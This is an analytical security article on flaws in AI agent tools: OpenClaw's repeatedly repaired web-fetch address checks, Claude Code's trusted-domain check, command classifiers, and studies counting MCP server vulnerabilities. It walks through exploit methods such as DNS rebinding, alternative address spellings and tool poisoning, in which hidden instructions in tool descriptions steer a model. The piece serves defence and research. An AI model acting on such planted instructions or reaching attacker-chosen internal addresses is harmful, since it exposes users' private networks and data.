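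In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 that it missed, and 110 got past both. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack the classifier with synthetic examples. After improvements, the classifier missed 7% of them. Apollo designed those attacks to find weak points, so its miss rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

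A model that checks commands can consider what the user asked for, which a pattern can't. But it still checks a command before the shell has interpreted it, and its mistakes are harder to predict than a regular expression's. The command can also contain text addressed to the model checking it. Adversa names this risk but didn't test any agent's model-based check. Hermes's developers warn that their command rules are "not a complete shell interpreter", and tell users who need real containment to rely on operating-system permissions and an isolated environment.

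## OpenClaw's web fetching: one address check repaired many times

A tool that fetches web pages can misjudge an address, much as a command filter can misjudge how the shell will read a line of text. The resolver, proxy or browser that makes the connection may interpret the address differently from the tool. The public record of this problem is unusually full for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Between January and April 2026, its maintainers released seven repairs, and a few smaller ones, to the checks that should keep its web tools away from private machines.

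Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. It runs on its user's own computer, takes requests through messaging apps such as Signal and Telegram, and works with language models from several companies. By March 2026 it had 247,000 stars (public bookmarks) on GitHub. Its version numbers begin with the year and month.

### What a fetch tool has to refuse

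Suppose Ana runs OpenClaw on a computer at home and asks it to summarise a stranger's recipe page. OpenClaw fetches the page from inside her home network, where her printer and door camera also answer requests. The stranger can't reach those devices from the internet, but if the page gets OpenClaw to fetch another address, OpenClaw can reach them on the stranger's behalf.

A fetch tool should refuse the address of the machine it runs on, because local programs often trust any request from the same computer. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents* (Waqas, 2026) describes the risk with one such program, Ollama, which runs language models locally. Because of a flaw in the network configuration of NemoClaw, NVIDIA's companion software for OpenClaw, malicious websites could reach Ollama and plant lasting instructions in a user's agents.

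The tool should also refuse the address ranges that standards bodies reserve for private networks, such as Ana's. On a rented cloud server, it also has to refuse the metadata service, a web service at a fixed address that gives the server information about itself, often including temporary passwords for other parts of the owner's account.

OpenClaw's developers put these rules into shared code that they call the SSRF guard. Let R(h, t) be the address that a resolver returns for host name h at time t, and let B be the set of forbidden addresses. The guard should ensure that

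the address the tool connects to ∉ B,

where ∉ means "is not in". Each of the seven flaws broke this rule in a different way.

### January: a host name resolved twice

From early on, OpenClaw's fetch tool, `web_fetch`, looked up the host name and refused private addresses. It then passed the host name to a network function, which looked it up again. The developers had assumed that both lookups would return the same address.

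The owner of a domain decides what the domain's name server answers, and can change the answer at any moment. Changing it between the check and the request is called DNS rebinding, after the Domain Name System that translates names into addresses. If Ana's agent fetches a page from `soup.example`, a hostile owner could arrange this:

| Step | What OpenClaw does | Address it receives for `soup.example` | Result |
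|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | looks up the name for the check | a public web server | the check passes |
| 2 | looks up the name for the request | Ana's printer | the tool contacts the printer |

The guard had tested R(h, t₁) ∉ B, but the tool connected to R(h, t₂).

VulDB's *Submit #795224*, a report by the user ZAST.AI, calls this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Bishop and Dilger's condition that someone untrusted can change what a name refers to is much easier to meet on a network, because attackers already control where their own host names point. To redirect a file name, an attacker needs some way to change a directory on the victim's computer.

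As with files, the remedy is to look up the name once, check the address, and connect to that same address. This is called DNS pinning, and the pinned address serves the same purpose as a file descriptor. The program still sends the original host name with the request, because one web server may host many sites and uses the name to select the right one.

Version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-6011. The public records identify the fix only by its commit, but OpenClaw's later advisories describe a guard that pins addresses. GitLab's *CVE-2026-6011* (2026) appeared on 10 April, more than two months after the January version. It does not mention pinning and attributes the flaw to "some unknown functionality" in the fetch tool, although ZAST.AI's report explains the cause in two sentences.

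WeKnora, Tencent's framework for searching and analysing documents, had the same flaw in a tool with the same name. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-30858 Detail*, an attacker without an account could use DNS rebinding to reach private addresses through the server. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-23801 · Weknora+1 · Weknora+1* (2026) attributes the flaw to incomplete pinning, so WeKnora's developers may have tried the right fix but missed part of it. Version 0.3.0 fixes the flaw.

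### February: an unguarded tool and a second spelling

The January repair protected `web_fetch`, but OpenClaw's image tool could also download pictures from the web, and it never called the guard. OSV's *GHSA-56f2-hvwg-5743* (2026) reports that the image tool would contact the local machine, private networks and cloud metadata services. Version 2026.2.2 sends the tool's downloads through the guard, which checks and pins addresses and handles redirects more strictly.

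The maintainers describe several limits on the harm the flaw could do. An attacker first had to influence the image tool's arguments. The tool also expected a picture, so it would normally reject the text that a metadata service returns, and it couldn't send the special headers that some metadata services require. The maintainers list camera snapshots among the things most directly exposed, so Ana's door camera would have been a better target than a cloud password.

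The same version closed a similar gap in the code that downloaded attachments. AISLE, a security company that uses AI to look for flaws, describes in *CVE-2026-28467* how OpenClaw could fetch an internal address and send the response as an attachment. Anthropic's Git server had the same kind of gap. It checked the repository's path but not the paths of the files to stage.

Twelve version-days later the guard itself turned out to have a blind spot. The internet uses two kinds of address. An older IPv4 address has 32 bits and a newer IPv6 address has 128, and the IPv6 standard includes a way to write an IPv4 address inside an IPv6 one. If v is the IPv4 address as a number, the longer address is

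n = 65,535 × 2³² + v.

An IPv4 address can be written as an IPv6 address in several ways. For example, 192.0.2.7, an address reserved for examples, can be written as `::ffff:192.0.2.7` or `0:0:0:0:0:ffff:c000:207`. OSV's *GHSA-jrvc-8ff5-2f9f* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's guard did not reliably recognise private addresses in the second, full form, so a request to the local machine could pass as a request to a public one. Version 2026.2.14 fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-26324.

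A program can avoid this mistake by converting every address to a number before comparing it, so that spelling no longer matters. That would not have been enough to prevent the flaw described in GitLab's *GHSA-8cp7-rp8r-mg77* (2026). ISATAP, a method for carrying IPv6 traffic over older networks, also puts an IPv4 address inside an IPv6 one, but the rest of the number is different. A developer who doesn't know this format exists won't know to check it for a private address.

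Host names have alternative spellings too. The Domain Name System treats a name as the same with or without a dot at the end. Cybersecurity Help's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) in OpenClaw* describes another flaw, in which a host name with a final dot got past OpenClaw's policy.

### March: citations, proxies and missing ranges

OpenClaw can search the web through Google's Gemini, and it follows the redirects in the citations to find the cited pages. It ran the guard on these redirects, but with a policy that allowed private networks. Google doesn't control where a cited website sends its visitors, so the site's owner could have redirected OpenClaw to an internal address. GCVE's *GHSA-G99V-8HWM-G76G* (2026) doesn't explain why the policy allowed private networks. Perhaps the developers thought the links were safe because they came from Google.

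A redirected request can pass through several hosts, and the guard has to apply the strict rule to each one. Version 2026.3.1 does this for citations by using the guard's default policy, which blocks private addresses. This fixes CVE-2026-31989.

The next version, 2026.3.2, fixed a flaw that affected only installations set up to use a proxy, a server that makes requests for other computers. Many companies send their web traffic through one. Programs learn about the proxy from environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to them. When these were present, OpenClaw's guard still looked up and checked an address, but the request could then go through the proxy without using that address. The developers had assumed that the part of the program that makes connections would always use the pinned address.

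OSV's *GHSA-8mvx-p2r9-r375* (2026) describes this flaw as a gap between resolution "at check time" and routing at connection time, and labels it both SSRF and a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. A request could reach any private machine accessible to the proxy, even if the computer running OpenClaw could not reach that machine itself.

The fix for this flaw, CVE-2026-22181, keeps the pinned connection for untrusted addresses and ignores the proxy for them unless the operator explicitly chooses to use it. Some operators have to use it because their network allows no other way out. OpenClaw's documentation advises them to do so only if they control the proxy and it enforces its own rules after looking up the name. This advice is sensible because only the proxy can then check which address the request will reach. OpenClaw can therefore no longer guarantee the result.

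The third March repair, in version 2026.3.28, added four special-purpose ranges of IPv6 addresses to the list of forbidden addresses. According to OSV's *GHSA-g86v-f9qv-rh6m* (2026), the guard had treated these ranges as public. It accepted any address that it didn't recognise as special. OSV's *GHSA-4rqq-w8v4-7p47* (2026) reports that the guard also missed several special-purpose IPv4 ranges.

Blocking every reserved address range can break legitimate setups. Some proxy programs give each website a made-up address from a reserved range and translate it later, and a strict address check blocks those addresses. OpenClaw therefore has two settings that each allow one such range. According to the documentation, users should leave each setting off unless their proxy controls that range and restricts destinations itself.

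### April: a browser that did its own lookup

OpenClaw can also control a web browser, for pages that need clicks or a login. Before opening a page, OpenClaw looked up the host name and checked the address. The browser, Chromium, then did its own lookup, which could return a different address. This was the same DNS rebinding flaw as January's, in a different tool.

Pinning is harder here because Chromium makes the connection, not OpenClaw, so the maintainers chose a blunter repair for CVE-2026-43582. In version 2026.4.10, under a restrictive policy, the browser refuses any host name that the user hasn't put on an allowlist, according to GCVE's *GHSA-XQ94-R468-QWGJ* (2026). This is another case of failing closed, since OpenClaw can't determine where Chromium will connect. Users who want the strict policy must list sites in advance, which makes the browser much less useful for general browsing.

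The repair probably did little for anyone who had kept the default settings. NixOS's *OpenClaw < 2026.4.14* reports that before version 2026.4.14 the browser's default policy allowed private networks. Under that policy the browser would open a private address directly, so an attacker needed no bypass.

In a later browser flaw, a click or other action on a page could lead to a private address, according to NixOS's *OpenClaw < 2026.5.18*. In another, OpenClaw took a snapshot of a page without checking which address the browser had reached. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-62227* (2026) lists the snapshot flaw as affecting versions from 2026.4.14 until the fix in 2026.5.26. Version 2026.4.14 also tightened the default policy, so earlier versions may have had no rule for the snapshot to break.

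Version 2026.6.6 fixed another flaw. When OpenClaw looked for a browser to control, it accepted addresses that its policy should have blocked. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62197* (2026), dated 13 July, records this flaw. A browser can reach a new address through a typed URL, a redirect, a click or a script, so checking only the first address leaves later ones unchecked.

### A trusted domain in Claude Code

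Claude Code's fetch tool usually asked the user before contacting a website, but skipped this step for a list of trusted domains such as `docs.python.org`. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24052 Detail*, it identified these domains by testing whether the host name began with a trusted name.

Anthropic's file server compared directories the same way, but the mistake is worse with domains. A path starts with the outermost directory, while the part of a host name that determines who owns it comes last. In the advisory's example, `modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com` belongs to the owner of `example.com`, who can put anything in front of that name. An attacker only had to register a domain to exploit this flaw, whereas the path flaw required a directory with a suitable name beside the allowed one.

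A correct check compares whole parts of the host name and the trusted domain, as for paths, but starts from the right. In the advisory's example, the host name ends in "com" and the trusted domain in "io", so the first comparison fails. If a list should cover only the exact domain, the check must also require the same number of parts.

Unlike the OpenClaw flaws, which gave a stranger access to machines inside a network, this one could leak part of a user's project. A web request can carry data to whoever receives it, and the tool could send one to the wrong domain without asking the user. Anthropic fixed the flaw, which has a high severity score of 7.1, in version 1.0.111. The advisory lists it under open redirects instead of SSRF, so a search for SSRF flaws by CWE number would miss it.

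### Carelessness or close scrutiny

Seven repairs to one kind of check in under three months could mean that the developers were careless or that many people were looking for flaws. The severity scores vary too much to rank the flaws, so they don't help to tell which explanation is right.

| Fixed version | Flaw | Published scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2026.1.29 | host name resolved twice | 2.9 and 5.6 |
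| 2026.2.2 | image tool without a guard | 7.6 |
| 2026.2.14 | local address in another spelling | 7.5 |
| 2026.3.1 | redirects from search citations | 5.3, 7.4 and 8.7 |
| 2026.3.2 | proxy used instead of the pinned address | 6.1 |
| 2026.3.28 | missing IPv6 ranges | 3.1, 5.1 and 7.1 |
| 2026.4.10 | browser resolved the name itself | 4.9 |

Some of the spread in scores comes from different versions of the scoring system. OSV's *GHSA-52vj-fvrv-7q82* (2026) gives the January flaw 5.6 under version 3 and 2.9 under version 4. But scorers also disagree within a version. For the missing IPv6 ranges, the maintainers' advisory gives a version 3 score of 3.1 (low), while NixOS's *CVE-2026-41361* gives 7.1 (high). OSV's *CVE-2026-41361* (2026) rates the same flaw medium under version 4.

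The citation flaw has two scores under version 4, 5.3 in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-31989* (2026) and 8.7 in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-26229 · Openclaw · Openclaw* (2026). The 8.7 is based on a severe loss of integrity and no loss of confidentiality, which is odd for a flaw whose stated effect is to make OpenClaw request internal pages. WeKnora's rebinding flaw scores 7.5 under version 3, against 5.6 for OpenClaw's, mainly because WeKnora's scorer considered such an attack easy and OpenClaw's considered it difficult. Mondoo, which lists the 4.9 for the browser flaw, also shows that flaw as difficult to exploit.

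None of the seven has a critical score, but the individual mistakes are more informative than the scores. The mistakes in the image tool and the citations are hard to excuse because OpenClaw already had a guard that refused private addresses. The developers had left it out of the image tool and loosened it for citations. Rebinding and alternative spellings of an address are old problems too, and a developer who had read MITRE's entry on SSRF would have known to test redirects and unusual ways of writing an address.

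The proxy flaw is easier to forgive, because the check and the pinned connection were both correct and failed only in combination with a setting from elsewhere. Somebody probably found the missing IPv6 ranges by closely comparing the guard's list with the official registers of reserved addresses. Addresses in those ranges don't reach anything on most home networks.

There is good evidence of that scrutiny. Public records name a different finder for each of six of the seven flaws, including ZAST.AI and a researcher at Tencent. In a post on OpenClaw's blog, Steinberger counts 1,309 security reports by the end of April and says the maintainers closed more than half as invalid. By the spring of 2026, OpenClaw was a poor example of AISLE's argument that people trust agent software far more than anyone has examined it. The argument may be true of agents in general, though AISLE has an interest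 in making it.

The maintainers also worked quickly. They assessed the proxy flaw on 2 March and had published the fix and the advisory by the evening of 3 March, whereas the Git server's users waited 176 days. But each repair dealt only with the reported case and left similar ones for others to report, perhaps because the maintainers worked so fast. The April browser flaw, for example, was the same problem as January's in a different tool.

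Steinberger admits that real bugs remain and that OpenClaw "moves fast and does weird stuff". He also argues that most of the hardening targets threats that arise when several people share an agent, whereas OpenClaw "is built for one trusted person per agent". This defence works for some of the reports but is weak for web fetching. Even if Ana is the only person who talks to her agent, it will still open addresses that strangers chose, because search results and links contain them.

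Similar flaws have kept appearing in other projects. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-92576* (2026) lists a critical SSRF flaw from September in nanobot, another agent. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026), published on 2 December, gives a score of 9.2 to a flaw in `mcp-fetch-server`, an MCP server that fetches web pages. The flaw is in two functions, `validateUrl` and `validateResolvedIp`. The names suggest that the developer knew both the address and the result of the lookup need checking, but still got the check wrong. Version 1.2.0 fixes the flaw.

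Trail of Bits has since audited OpenClaw. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a machine-written summary of the project's own post, reports that the audit confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical. One recurring problem was that OpenClaw acted on something different from what it had checked.

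## How common these bugs are

The bugs described so far are in programs that researchers chose to examine, so they don't show how many other agent tools have the same bugs. To find out, researchers have counted published vulnerabilities, scanned source code automatically, and tested whether attacks work. The counts depend heavily on which programs people look at. Scans cover thousands of programs but raise many false alarms, while tests give more reliable results for far fewer programs.

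No study gives a reliable rate for agent tools in general. The best hand-checked data imply that roughly 2 to 4% of open-source MCP servers have an exploitable flaw, though this estimate may be too low. A much higher figure, 82%, is widely repeated.

### Where the 82% figure comes from

In *Your MCP Server Is Probably Vulnerable*, Blaine warns developers that of 2,614 MCP implementations, "82% were vulnerable to path traversal". The figure comes from the security company Endor Labs. In the company's own article, Kennedy makes a different claim about the same sample, that 82% "use file system operations prone to Path Traversal".

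Almost any program that opens a file by name fits Kennedy's description. A server that only reads its own settings file at startup would count, even though no tool call can influence that path. So would a server with a perfect path check. The figure therefore shows how many servers use file functions, not how many use them unsafely. The same is true of Kennedy's other percentages, which include 67% for functions related to code injection, 34% for command injection and 6% for SQL injection, in which an attacker's data changes a database query.

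Kennedy took these numbers from an earlier Endor Labs report, *State of Dependency Management 2025* (Plate and Compagna, 2025). According to its summary, 82% of MCP servers "use sensitive APIs that require careful security controls". Sensitive APIs (here, library functions that are risky if misused) include more than file functions. The summary describes an analysis of 10,663 repositories and doesn't mention the smaller sample. Both descriptions of the 82% could be true if nearly every server that calls a sensitive function also calls a file function. Under either description, the 82% is not a count of exploitable bugs.

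An October 2026 study by Huang and colleagues gives a lower figure even for the use of files. They had a language model read what each MCP server's tools offered, and it found some ability to handle files in 2,131 of 4,806 servers, or 44%. The figure is probably lower because many servers open files that their tools never expose to the model.

### Published vulnerabilities

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) describes a dataset published in November 2026. The researchers searched the CVE catalogue for records from January 2025 to February 2026 that mentioned MCP. They got 119 results, many of them irrelevant because MCP is also an abbreviation in chip packaging, industrial control and healthcare. After removing duplicates and invalid entries, they read the remaining 108 and rejected 72 that had nothing to do with the protocol. They then dropped 12 that mentioned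 it only in passing or lacked confirmed details, leaving 24 cases, each a single CVE record.

Of the 24 cases, seven are command injection, five are path traversal and four are remote code execution. Together these make up two thirds of the total, and command injection and path traversal alone account for half. Remote code execution, in which an attacker runs code on someone else's computer, is an effect that several kinds of bug can have. The researchers counted the Git server's argument injection as command injection, and they assigned none of the 24 to SSRF.

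The researchers say they kept all the high-severity cases known from public advisories, but their list lacks the two flaws Beber found in Anthropic's file server, which have high official scores, and the command injection in the Framelink server. Adding these three would raise the combined share only from 66.7% to 70%, so the mix of bugs looks fairly stable even though the total is too low.

The set has only 24 records, so it depends on a few people's choices. Three of the records come from Anthropic's Git server, because Cyata decided to examine it. The high share of serious flaws (21 of 24 are rated high or critical) may partly reflect which flaws people choose to register. The dates can't show a trend, since 20 of the records give only a year.

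In July, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) published a larger set in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. They searched the US government's vulnerability database for the same keyword, up to the same month, and kept 35 CVE records from 116 results. They added 18 flaws from issues they judged valid on the GitHub pages of 100 popular servers, which brought the total to 53 flaws in 45 servers.

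In 43 of the 53 cases (81%), untrusted input reached a sensitive operation. Of these, 27 were command injection, nine were path traversal, three were SSRF, two were code injection and two were SQL injection. The other ten cases involved unauthorised access or DNS rebinding.

The two datasets probably share many records, so their similar results aren't independent confirmation. Yet from nearly the same search results, He and colleagues found 11 published flaws in MCP servers, while Shi and colleagues found 35, about three times as many. This gap is hard to explain, though definitions may account for part of it, because He and colleagues put 13 of their 24 cases under client programs and development kits.

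Shi and colleagues also examined 41 repairs. On average, developers changed about 204 lines of code in three files, far more than the few lines that fixed Anthropic's file server. Four of the repairs left the flaw exploitable. In one weak repair, the developer of Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to plain formatted text, added a check for private addresses, but a user then pointed out that attackers could still get around it. Fixed flaws took an average of 37 days to repair, and the unfixed ones had been public for an average of 92 days when the researchers stopped counting.

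### OpenClaw's 470 advisories

OpenClaw has had enough security reports to show which parts of an agent attract them. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts the 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026 by the part of the program that contained the flaw.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
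| gateway, which connects the other parts and checks who may use them | 121 | 26% |
| messaging channels | 119 | 25% |
| command-policy engine, which decides whether a command may run | 77 | 16% |
| tool dispatch, which starts the tools the model requests | 69 | 15% |
| container boundary | 39 | 8% |
| plugins and skills | 28 | 6% |
| everything else | 17 | 4% |

The gateway and the messaging channels account for just over half. Many of the channel flaws don't involve paths, shells or web addresses. OpenClaw supports 15 messaging platforms, and the code for several of them identified people by their display names, which anyone can change. If Ana had allowed only her sister Marta to give the agent orders, a stranger could have renamed an account "Marta" and given it orders too. This mistake accounts for 13 of the 35 channel advisories in an earlier version of the data from February. The fix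 is to check the permanent account number that the platform assigns.

The 77 advisories for the command-policy engine mostly stem from the assumption that a command's text shows what it will do. Claude Code's early filter failed because of the same assumption. The engine's share of all advisories fell from 24% in February to 16% in April, even though its count rose from 46 to 77, because reports about the gateway and the channels grew faster. These shares depend on where people look for bugs as well as where the bugs are.

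The researchers sorted the advisories by where each flaw occurs, so their table doesn't show how many concern SSRF or path traversal. For example, one gateway flaw let a tool call choose the address to which OpenClaw connected and sent its access token. This is SSRF, but the researchers counted it under the gateway. They presumably counted the repeated fixes to OpenClaw's address checks under tool dispatch.

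In a second OpenClaw study, *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (October 2026), Akhond, Khatun and Uddin used weakness types to classify concerns that users and developers had raised in public. Two language models filtered more than 25,000 Reddit posts down to 1,218 candidates, and people kept 162 of them. The researchers also kept 180 of 358 security issues from OpenClaw's GitHub page. They assigned 521 CWE labels in all to the problems described in these posts and issues.

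A label means only that a report contains evidence of a weakness. The researchers didn't test whether anyone could exploit it. One post can have several labels. For example, one Reddit post described an exposed gateway, a disabled sandbox, unprotected passwords and missing logs. Reddit posts averaged two labels each and GitHub issues about one, so Reddit, the less technical source, supplied 63% of all labels.

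Access control was the largest group, with 184 labels, followed by sensitive data exposure with 96, injection with 87, execution with 61 and network with 22. These groups are broader than their names suggest. "Injection" includes prompt injection, and "execution" includes untrusted plugins. SSRF, the most common label in the network group, accounts for at most 22 of the 521, or 4%.

Although the two studies count different things, both find more problems with controlling who may use OpenClaw than with commands or web requests. This is good evidence about OpenClaw, but a coding assistant with no messaging channels and no gateway could have quite a different mix of problems.

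### A sweep of 19,000 repositories

Researchers at the security company TrendAI used language models to search for flaws. In the first pass, an agent based on Google's Gemini read the code in more than 19,000 MCP server repositories and flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities. Oliveira and Fiser report in *Hunt Them All* that the agent tended to flag every potential problem, even when they told it not to. In a second pass, the same model removed obvious errors and kept just over 15,000.

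The researchers then gave a random sample of 2,287 flags to another agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which accepted 438. They reviewed those by hand and confirmed 93, or 4.1% of the sample. Each confirmed case is one flaw that a person judged exploitable from reading the code.

More than half of the 438 failed because the agent had ignored the context. For example, it reported that an attacker could use SQL injection to change a database that the server already let its callers change. The researchers also set aside some flaws in local servers, reasoning that anyone who could talk to the server directly would already have access. That may be too strict, since an attacker without direct access can use prompt injection instead. The researchers acknowledge that attackers might still exploit some of the rejected flaws.

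From the sample, Oliveira and Fiser estimate that between 600 and 1,650 repositories contain exploitable vulnerabilities. Their central figure comes from this calculation:

93 ÷ 2,287 ≈ 4.1%, and 4.1% × 19,000 ≈ 770.

The 4.1% is a share of flagged vulnerabilities, but they multiply it by the number of repositories. (Elsewhere in the article, the same range describes vulnerabilities instead of repositories.) The sample came from about 15,000 flags, so the calculation should be

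4.1% × 15,000 ≈ 610 vulnerabilities.

The number of affected repositories is smaller still, because one repository can have several flaws. The 93 confirmed flaws were in 68 repositories. At that ratio, 610 flaws would be in about 450 repositories, or 2.3% of the total. The true number is probably lower, because a larger sample would find more flaws in the same repositories. Oliveira and Fiser allow that the Claude agent may have wrongly discarded up to 40% of the real flaws, which would raise the share to about 4%. Nobody measured how many flaws the first pass missed.

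The columns below compare the confirmed flaws with the published ones. They show the 24 CVE records from He and colleagues, the 53 cases from Shi and colleagues, and TrendAI's 93.

| Kind of flaw | 24 CVE records | 53 records and issues | 93 confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| command injection and other code execution | 46% | 55% | 23% |
| path traversal | 21% | 17% | 19% |
| SQL injection | 0% | 4% | 26% |
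| SSRF | 0% | 6% | no figure given |
| unauthorised access | 8% | 11% | 8% |

Path traversal makes up about a fifth of the cases in each column. SQL injection is almost absent from the published records but was the most common flaw in the sweep. Perhaps the people who register CVEs concentrate on popular developer tools and give database servers less attention.

The SQL injection result also shows that calling a function is a poor predictor of a bug. In Kennedy's figures, 82% of servers call file functions, which can allow path traversal, and only 6% call functions tied to SQL injection. Yet TrendAI confirmed more cases of SQL injection than of path traversal.

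### The filesystem study's three-part test

Huang and colleagues attacked running servers instead of only reading code. They started with 21,097 listings from nine registries (public directories of MCP servers). Only 7,222 were open-source programs that they could try to run locally, and they classified the tools of 4,806. The programs that dropped out weren't random. For example, 86% of the Python servers started successfully, compared with 12% of the Rust servers.

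The study's most prominent figure is the 16.4% of servers (787) that could handle files although their category suggested otherwise. The researchers treat this mismatch as a screening signal. It need not be a fault, because a server that gives an agent a memory, for example, has to store that memory somewhere.

Next, a language model checked the source code and found at least one possible flaw in 2,818 (66%) of the 4,292 servers for which it returned results. The researchers selected candidates for the live test from these. For each candidate, software drafted a policy that listed the places the tool should need. The researchers put a file with a fake password outside those places and a harmless file inside them, then made three attempts.

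| Request | Sandbox | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| a crafted request for the fake password | off | the response contains the password |
| an ordinary request for the harmless file | on | the tool works normally |
| the same crafted request | on | the response doesn't contain the password |

The researchers counted an instance as confirmed when all three attempts had the required result. The first attempt shows that the flaw is real, the second that the tool still works in the sandbox, and the third that the sandbox stops the attack. One full run of the test used CVE-2026-27735, the staging flaw in Anthropic's Git server.

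The study confirmed 150 instances. An instance is a pair of one tool and one policy, so a server with several faulty tools can count more than once. For 136 of them, the evidence was the fake password, which appeared in the first response but not the third. For the other 14, it was a different sign, such as a file the tool had written.

Huang and colleagues conclude that isolation by the operating system "reliably enforces least-privilege boundaries". The 150 instances can't support this, because a case in which the sandbox failed would not have been among them. Let A be the number of candidates that passed the first two attempts, and C the number that also passed the third. Then

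success rate of the sandbox = C ÷ A.

The paper gives C, which is 150, but not A, so we can't tell how often the sandbox failed. It could have been almost never, if A was 151, or half the time, if A was 300. The results do show that a sandbox, at least the macOS one the researchers used, can stop these attacks without breaking the tool.

The number of candidates tested is also missing, so the 150 bugs don't give a rate of vulnerable servers. If each bug were in a different server, they would affect 3% of the 4,806 servers, but many of those servers were never tested. The test also mostly looked for leaked contents, so it would usually miss a tool that overwrote a file outside its directory and returned nothing.

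Whether an access counts as a flaw depends on the drafted policy, and the researchers did not measure how accurate those drafts were. Suppose Ana has a tool that is meant to read recipes anywhere on her computer. If the drafted policy limited the tool to one directory, a legitimate read outside that directory would look like path traversal.

Faulty checks outnumbered missing ones in the scan of source code, at 62% of findings to 36%, but the order was apparently reversed in the live tests. Only 38 of the 150 confirmed instances involved getting past an existing check, and the other 112 seem to have had none. A plain path was enough in 144 of the 150. The subtle errors in Anthropic's file server may therefore be less typical than the error in its Git server, which never checked its limit at all.

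These tests start with the tool call and don't check whether a model would make it. Shi and colleagues tested that step on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, using 792 malicious prompts they wrote from their set of 53 flaws. Without any defence, 57% of the attempts succeeded. A newer model might refuse more often, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents.

### Are some of the flaws new in kind?

Most of these studies describe familiar bugs in a new setting. In a close look at six of their cases, He and colleagues found that none needed a new attack technique. Padilla (2026) disagrees in part, arguing in *Exposed by Design* that some flaws are "native to MCP's design" and that existing security tools don't test for them.

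Padilla tested servers that anyone can reach over the internet, not local programs such as Anthropic's file and Git servers. Four searches in July found 640 working servers, and Padilla's software tested 414 of them. After reviewing the software's stronger findings by hand, Padilla considered 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting, about one for every six servers tested. Of these, 49 were still confidential when the paper came out.

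Other numbers in the paper need more caution. Padilla reports that 92% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a common standard for granting access to an online service, but some of those servers used other credentials. In one of the July searches, 106 of 464 servers (23%) needed no credentials at all. The evidence for one SSRF flaw was that a request took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3. The delay suggests that the server tried to contact an internal address, but it doesn't show that anything there replied.

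One of Padilla's examples of a new flaw is path traversal through a cursor. A server with a long list to return can send the first page with a cursor, a piece of text that the client sends back to get the next page. Suppose a recipe server uses file names as cursors and opens whatever file the returned cursor names. A client could change the cursor to the path of one of Ana's letters.

The bug is ordinary path traversal, although a cursor is a new place to put a path. The server's developer trusted the cursor because the server had issued it, and forgot that the client could change it. The old remedies still work. The server can check the canonical path or use fixed identifiers as cursors. Padilla is right that a scanner that tries only each tool's named arguments would miss the flaw, which is a reason to extend the scanner to cursors.

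Padilla's own list of ten categories also weakens the general claim of novelty. Padilla describes missing access control, weak authentication and resource exhaustion as well-understood web failures, and the list includes command injection, which is older than the web. Tool poisoning, where a server hides instructions to the model in a tool's description, has a stronger claim to be new. An ordinary program only displays such a description, but a model may act on it. A correct check on paths or commands wouldn't remove the hidden instructions, although it could limit what the model does after reading them.

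Even tool poisoning has a variant that is an old kind of bug, a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. In this variant, which security researchers call a rug pull, a server changes a tool's description after the user has approved the tool, so the model acts on a different description from the one the user checked.

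## Why the known fixes did not carry over

Most of the flaws in agent tools are old and have long-known fixes. Several developers knew about the flaws and had written the right check, but it still failed. In every group of cases, the computer acted on something different from what the program had checked.

| Case | What the program checked | What the computer acted on | Why they differed | Kind of fix |
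|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's file server | the start of a path's text, then the canonical path | the file the kernel opened | a sibling directory's name began the same way; a `catch` block discarded a refusal | a stricter comparison of canonical paths |
| Anthropic's Git server | at first nothing, later the repository but not the files | the repository and files in the request | no code compared them with the user's setting | add the check; let Git apply its own rule to files |
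| six coding assistants | the link's own path | the link's target | the tool didn't resolve the link, or couldn't | resolve links before checking and asking |
| command filters | the text of a command | the words the shell produced, as the program read them | the filter parsed the text differently | list the permitted options; ask when unsure |
| OpenClaw's web fetching | one lookup of a host name | the address that the connection reached | a second lookup, a proxy or a browser chose again | connect to the checked address, or refuse unlisted sites |

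The way a check failed is a clue to the cause. Some checks were missing. The Git server never compared a request with the user's setting, and OpenClaw's image tool never called the address guard. Others were wrong, such as the comparison of opening characters in the file server and Claude Code. In the file server's link flaw, the check was right, but the error handling undid it. Sometimes a correct check covered only part of the program, as when the Git server's December fix checked the repository but not the files to stage.

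Ignorance of path traversal is a poor explanation for the flaws in the well-known products, because developers who write code to resolve symbolic links know that links are a danger. It may better explain the flaws in the many small servers. A developer who doesn't know about path traversal may write no check, and 112 of the 150 flaws that Huang and colleagues confirmed seem to have involved none.

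### A rewrite of old Unix commands

Each bug fix in old software leaves a few lines of code, often without a comment, and a programmer who starts from scratch doesn't have those lines to learn from. A recent rewrite of some very old Unix programs provides a test of this idea that doesn't involve agents.

GNU coreutils is a collection of basic commands, such as `cp` for copying files and `rm` for deleting them. The uutils project rewrote them in Rust, a language whose compiler rules out many memory errors, and Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, made the rewrite the default in Ubuntu 25.10. Canonical's own review had raised serious concerns, so the company also hired the security firm Zellic to audit the rewrite. According to Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils*, the audit ran from December 2025 to March 2026 and found 113 issues.

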